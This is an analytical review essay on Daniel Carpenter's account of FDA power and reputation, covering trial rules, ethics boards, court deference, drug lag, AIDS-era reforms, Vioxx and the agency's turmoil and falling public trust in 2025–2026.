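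Many of these ideas may have come from outside the FDA. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues had published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. Hill and North American researchers such as Harry Gold of Cornell then began to set out general rules for testing drugs, including the stages that development should follow. Junod acknowledges that in the early 1960s experts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and elsewhere knew more about good trials than the FDA did. According to Asterisk, some drug companies were already adopting randomised trials. In Reason Foundation's review, Whittington says the FDA developed its system with a favoured group of professors and company researchers.

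Still, good practice was far from universal. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. Louis Lasagna, a leading clinical pharmacologist, told Kefauver's hearings that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Before the Second World War, FDA scientists had published advice on trial design in the AMA's journal, with a disclaimer that it was "not a regulation". After 1962, a company that ignored such advice could be kept from selling its drug. The FDA deserves more credit for making the ideas compulsory than for the ideas themselves, and the term "conceptual power" slightly overstates that role. But officials still had to choose which of the scientists' ideas to require, and companies everywhere had to comply.

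### Ethics boards and foreign regulators

The FDA had too few people to examine every experiment, so it came to rely on local committees, now called institutional review boards. Kelsey traced the policy to a prison scandal. Two men who ran drug studies on prisoners also took the prisoners' blood, removed the plasma to sell and injected the red cells back. Their careless methods spread hepatitis, and several prisoners died. An Alabama inquiry recommended that an impartial board review prison research, as NIH had recently begun to require for the studies it funded. The FDA extended the idea to drug studies NIH did not fund. It could not vet all the committees in advance, so it added a paragraph about them to the form that investigators had to sign.

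Carpenter calls the boards "satellite regulators of early phase clinical trials". By his account there were about 5,000, and the FDA checked only the studies they approved, never those they turned down. It could therefore fault a board only for being too lenient. If the FDA disqualified a board, the whole university or hospital could lose federal research money and company funding. This is persuasive evidence that the agency's influence extended well beyond its own staff. Kelsey's account suggests that the arrangement began more as improvisation than as a plan to gain power, though an agency can also gain power without planning to.

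Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that regulators around the world had copied the three-phase system. Kelsey said Canada's laws were virtually the same as America's, and the FDA inspected important foreign studies before relying on them. But the copying was uneven. Britain, for example, did not require an IND for phase 1 studies, and companies moved some of their testing overseas.

China began reforming its drug reviews in 2015, hiring American experts to help and bringing its rules closer to those of the FDA and other major regulators. Asterisk, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese drugs' share of the world's drug-licensing deals has since grown from almost nothing to 26%. Its reviewer treats this as a result of the FDA's reputation. That is probably part of the explanation, but a Chinese company that wants to sell a drug in America has a good reason to follow American rules whatever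 it thinks of the FDA.

### Old drugs and the courts

The 1962 law also applied to drugs the FDA had already allowed on evidence of safety alone. Their makers had two years before the agency could withdraw a drug for lack of evidence that it worked. The FDA had a lot to review, since companies had filed some 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III*. In 1966 it hired the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the drugs. Thirty panels of experts rated each claim for each drug on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective".

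Getting the failed drugs off the market was harder. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts, including one against Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn. The agency then faced the prospect of a formal hearing for every drug it wanted to remove. Under its 1970 rules, letters from satisfied doctors were no longer enough to get a hearing, and a company needed positive results from at least two well-controlled studies.

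Hynson, Westcott & Dunning challenged this approach over Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour that the FDA had allowed in 1952. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit reversed the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing. The Supreme Court agreed in 1973 that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing, but it also endorsed the FDA's strict standard of evidence and upheld its power to deny a hearing when a company plainly had no adequate studies. This general ruling mattered far more than the decision on Lutrexin, because the FDA could now remove many old drugs without a trial-like hearing on each.

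Carpenter sees a "multidecade record of deference" by judges to the FDA and thinks the agency's reputation helped produce it. *Hynson* alone, like *Dotterweich*, is weak evidence for this because the justices were applying a strict law. Elizabeth Guo, a lawyer, tested the idea more systematically in *Ruling by Repute* (2019). Guo compared the FDA with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), using federal district and appeals court rulings from 1972 to 2014 on challenges to the agencies' actions. The sample contained all 258 eligible FDA cases and 402 EPA cases chosen at random within each year. Guo scored each opinion 1 if the judge was critical of the agency, 2 if neutral and 3 if openly admiring.

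The FDA averaged 2.23 and the EPA 1.96. Courts upheld the FDA in 74% of cases and the EPA in 55%. A judge who rules for an agency will probably write favorably about it, so Guo compared wins and losses separately. Among wins, the FDA still scored higher, at 2.36 against 2.15. Among losses, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

Guo then asked whether the tone of past opinions was related to later rulings. For the years after 1984, the study compared each agency's success rate over four years with its average tone score over the previous eight, controlling for its earlier success rate and the type of case. A score one point higher was associated with a success rate 56 percentage points higher. One point is half the scale, so a more realistic rise of 0.1 corresponds to a success rate about 5.6 percentage points higher. The link was weaker when the study used scores from only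 the previous four years, which fits Carpenter's view that reputation builds slowly.

However, the estimate is shaky because it rests on 24 observations from two agencies, and Guo scored the opinions knowing which agency had won. Guo also cautions that judges may have become less respectful of all agencies, which would lower both the scores and the success rates. We also can't tell from the figures whether a good reputation or good work made the difference. If the FDA brought better science to court than the EPA did, judges would have praised it more and ruled for it more often even if they had never heard of Frances Kelsey.

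## Drug delay, AIDS, Vioxx and the FDA's decline

Frances Kelsey became famous for delaying a bad drug for fourteen months, but hardly anybody outside Merrell would have noticed if the drug had been good. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, bases his main objection to the agency on this difference.

Miller wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a regulator can hurt the public by mistakenly approving a harmful product or by keeping a useful one from patients. The first mistake brings press attacks and congressional investigations and can end a career, while the second is "usually a nonevent". Reviewers therefore protect themselves by delaying approvals.

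### The cost of waiting

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers estimate a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would kill 2,000 more people than the drug saved. Another year of trials would settle the question. Approving the drug now would save a net 700 lives on average, while waiting would save nobody that year. But a reviewer who approves it now runs a one-in-ten risk of a scandal, which waiting would almost eliminate.

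Critics in the 1970s called the result the drug lag. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in America. This is good evidence that the American system had become slower or stricter, but weaker evidence of harm, because a simple count gives a lifesaving drug the same weight as a superfluous one. A similar count a few years earlier would have included thalidomide among the drugs available only in Britain.

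Tyler Cowen admired the book but wrote in Marginal Revolution that Carpenter was "overly dismissive" of the drug-lag argument. The complaint is fair as far as patients are concerned. Carpenter is mostly interested in whether the criticism changed the FDA, and he argues that it had little effect because the agency's opponents were divided. That doesn't make the criticism wrong. The former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk agrees, with qualifications, that long reviews delayed treatments, but says that the lag has now gone and that the FDA has recently been the fastest drug regulator in the world.

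Carpenter agrees with Miller that officials fear embarrassment. Miller expects this fear to cause delay nearly everywhere, but in Carpenter's theory its effect depends on who is watching, so an agency can also fear being blamed for slowness. The two accounts make different predictions once the people waiting for a drug become impossible to ignore.

### Cancer and AIDS patients

That began to happen with cancer. Melnick traces the new politics of patient groups to the dispute over laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot kernels. The National Cancer Institute, the government's cancer research body, thought the FDA was putting too many restrictions on trials of new treatments. Its challenge was harder to answer because the FDA couldn't dismiss the country's leading cancer scientists as quacks, as it could laetrile's promoters.

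AIDS brought much angrier criticism. In September 1986, researchers stopped a 282-patient trial of AZT, the first effective drug, ahead of schedule because 19 people taking a placebo had died and only one taking AZT had. The FDA approved AZT the following March, less than four months after the company applied. Patients wanted the same urgency for every promising drug, and in October 1988 about a thousand demonstrators surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland.

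The agency opened several faster routes to new drugs in these years. "Compassionate use" programmes let patients with no other options take drugs that were still in trials. Some drugs could be approved with fewer trials. Reviewers also became more willing to accept surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the benefit patients care about. A trial that measures deaths may take years, but a change in an AIDS patient's immune cell count shows up within months. From 1992 the FDA's rules allowed approval based on a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, provided the company confirmed the benefit later.

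A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. FDA advisers had made this objection to Genentech's clot-dissolving drug TPA in 1987.

Carpenter thinks the FDA adapted while keeping its principles and its power, whereas many histories of the period say that activists forced it to change. He argues that the real target of the attacks was the Reagan administration, and that critics overlooked how flexible the FDA had already been. The dates partly support him, since the FDA approved AZT well before the protest. But AZT was an easy case, because few trials produce a result as clear as 19 deaths to one. The broader rules on surrogate endpoints came four years after the protest, and it is hard to believe that the protesters had no influence on them.

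On either reading, the episode counts against Miller's expectation of delay nearly everywhere. According to Carpenter, the attacks over cancer and AIDS damaged the FDA's moral reputation and were "far more powerful than drug lag criticism" in changing what it did. Economists had already spent years making the general case for speed when dying patients argued for particular drugs in front of cameras.

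Carpenter's 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000 suggests that the same pressure affected less famous drugs. It linked shorter reviews to press coverage and wealthy patient groups. In its model, waiting lowers the risk of a bad approval but has drawbacks, which grow when patients and reporters complain about the delay. An official approves the drug once those drawbacks outweigh the value of the information that more waiting would provide.

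Miller's objection still applies to everyone else. If two diseases are equally serious but only one has a rich charity and regular newspaper coverage, the theory implies that patients with the other will wait longer, because the FDA suffers less for ignoring them.

### User fees and review deadlines

In 1992 the FDA, short of money and under pressure to review drugs faster, began collecting user fees and formally committed to meeting target dates for its reviews in return. Asterisk's reviewer credits the fees with faster reviews and with much of the growth in FDA staff, which more than doubled between 2008 and 2019.

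A deadline changes the balance between Miller's two errors because it makes delay visible. If a reviewer needs three more months, the agency misses a target, and Congress hears about it.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the results as first published, drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times higher odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times higher odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

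The FDA disagreed. Asterisk's reviewer joined the agency that year and remembers colleagues preparing a response. The estimate was fragile because few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying a handful of drugs could have changed the result substantially.

Hurried reviewers may overlook dangers, but the pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take until the deadline to review and cause more trouble afterwards. The fairest comparison is with drugs approved after their deadlines, since those were presumably difficult too. The study is suggestive evidence that pressure for speed leads to more safety problems, but I would not rely much on the figure of 5.5.

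### Vioxx and the drug reviewers

Safety problems that emerge after approval are awkward for the FDA because the people best placed to act on them are often those who approved the drug. The book's main example is Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, a company whose research the FDA had long trusted.

The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. The next year a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In 2002 the FDA added the finding to the label and left the drug on sale. Then a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004. (Melnick writes that the FDA withdrew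 its approval after Merck lost a $5 billion lawsuit. In fact Merck pulled the drug itself, and agreed to a settlement of about that size in 2007.)

Carpenter's explanation begins with how the FDA divided its work between clinical pharmacologists, who reviewed new drugs, and a separate office of epidemiologists, who monitored them once they were on sale. The pharmacologists dominated the agency and relied on randomised trials. The epidemiologists had lower status and worked with observational data, which at the FDA were patchy and unreliable. One epidemiologist complained that reviewers come to regard a drug they have approved as their "own child". The reviewing office preferred to change a drug's label rather than withdraw it.

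The reviewers also had a respectable scientific reason for caution. Patients who take a new painkiller may already be sicker than those who take an old one, so medical records can make a safe drug look dangerous. We can't tell from Vioxx alone whether the reviewers were defending their standards or their reputations, because both motives would have led to the same slow response. A better test would compare many drugs, to see whether the people who had approved a drug oversaw it differently from successors who had no approval of their own to defend.

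Miller thought the book too sympathetic to David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist who publicly contradicted the agency about the dangers of approved drugs. Miller may be right about Graham's wider campaign, but the placebo trial supported the critics on Vioxx. Carpenter attributes the Vioxx affair to a conflict within the FDA, whereas the law professors Rena Steinzor and Sidney Shapiro blamed budget cuts. Melnick replies that their own graphs show the FDA's budget rising significantly after 1990, which makes Carpenter's account more convincing.

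### Had the FDA's power declined by 2010?

In 2000, 61% of Americans said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, according to Asterisk, only 36% did. Carpenter concludes that both the agency's reputation and its power had "waned appreciably".

Melnick was surprised to read of the FDA's decline on page 730, after so many chapters on why the agency was powerful. Carpenter gives the decline fewer than 20 pages. He mentions several possible causes, including the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994, user fees, George W. Bush's appointees and the spread of patient groups allied with medical specialists, but doesn't choose between them. Melnick adds that a general turn against regulation can't be the whole explanation, since Congress had recently given the FDA authority over tobacco. His criticism is strong because, if power depends on what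 audiences believe, a history of its decline has to show how those audiences changed, and Carpenter says little about that.

Miller agrees that the FDA's reputation had withered but denies that its power had. Carpenter dates the political shift against the agency from the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, and Miller replies that the law mostly codified existing practice. Carpenter also saw earlier bills to test reviews by outside organisations as a threat to the FDA's gatekeeping. Miller points out that the FDA had already run such an experiment between 1992 and 1994. A contractor reviewed five applications to change drugs already on the market and agreed with the FDA on all five. That is mildly reassuring, but five such applications are little evidence of how a contractor would handle a new drug.

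Miller's legal evidence is stronger. In the decade before he wrote, Congress let the FDA dictate the wording of labels, order further trials as a condition of approval, and restrict how companies sold risky drugs. The agency's budget also grew rapidly. Miller cites longer trials and soaring development costs as further signs that the FDA had become stricter, but both trends could also have occurred because companies moved on to harder diseases.

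So an agency's legal power can grow while its reputation falls, and a scandal can cause both. Congress passed many of these new powers in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx. In 1938 and 1962 it had strengthened an agency that had just performed well, but in 2007 it strengthened one that had been slow. This complicates any simple claim that a good reputation brings power.

Carpenter's broader idea of power still partly applies here, because legal authority matters less if officials are reluctant to use it. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a muscular dystrophy drug, despite limited evidence that it worked. The agency was applying a weaker standard even though its legal veto was as strong as ever.

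### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The COVID-19 pandemic further complicated the link between the FDA's performance and its reputation. The agency authorised vaccines in record time, which Asterisk's reviewer considers a triumph, but then suffered one of the steepest falls in reputation in its history as opinion about the vaccines split along party lines.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of the agency, became Health Secretary in February 2025. Asterisk reports that the FDA then lost an estimated 15% of its staff and that its political leaders overruled career employees. In April 2025, for example, Sara Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). The FDA approved the vaccine in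 May, with new restrictions.

The agency's leaders did not last long either. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and Daily Intake (2026), a food and drug law blog, relayed two accounts of why. NBC's source said Makary had opposed authorising a fruit-flavoured vape, although FDA scientists had concluded that it met the legal standard. Politico's source said Kennedy had made the decision, with President Trump's approval. If NBC's source was right, Makary was the one who disagreed with the scientists, so this was not a simple case of politicians overruling them.

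Kyle Diamantas then served as acting commissioner until his own resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy chose Brenner to succeed him, also in an acting role. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job in November, and some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expect the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term.

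Despite all this, the weakened FDA could still set the standard of proof for a global drug industry. In December 2025 Commissioner Makary announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial, the main test of whether a drug works, instead of the traditional two. Eglovitch (2025), in *This Week at FDA*, notes that the agency had already often accepted a single trial with supporting evidence.

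Public trust has fallen further. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's long-running survey found that confidence in the FDA dropped significantly in 2025, after Trump's second term began (Rozansky, *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, 2026). KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 56% of adults had little or no confidence in agencies such as the FDA to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules. These questions differ from the ones behind the 61% and 36% figures, so the numbers don't form a single trend.

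The parties also switched positions, which the averages don't show. In AP-NORC (2026), which covered information from federal agencies in general, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in that information fell from 72% to 41% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. Much of the public seems to be judging agencies by who runs them. Carpenter's theory allows for audiences that disagree, but it holds that an agency's own conduct strongly shapes what they believe, and conduct can't easily explain why trust moved in opposite directions.

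We can't tell from the FDA's recent troubles whether a damaged reputation left it open to attack. Its standing had been falling for years before 2025, as the theory would require, but the staff cuts, the new leadership and the latest loss of trust arrived almost together. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, is a useful comparison because its public standing had held up. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) reports that 77% of Americans trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2025. The administration fired the agency's director that August anyway, and trust had fallen to 50% by the following spring.

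Carpenter could answer that an agency needs the trust of the party in power rather than that of the general public. But five months before the CDC's director lost her job, 63% of Republicans also trusted the agency's recommendations.
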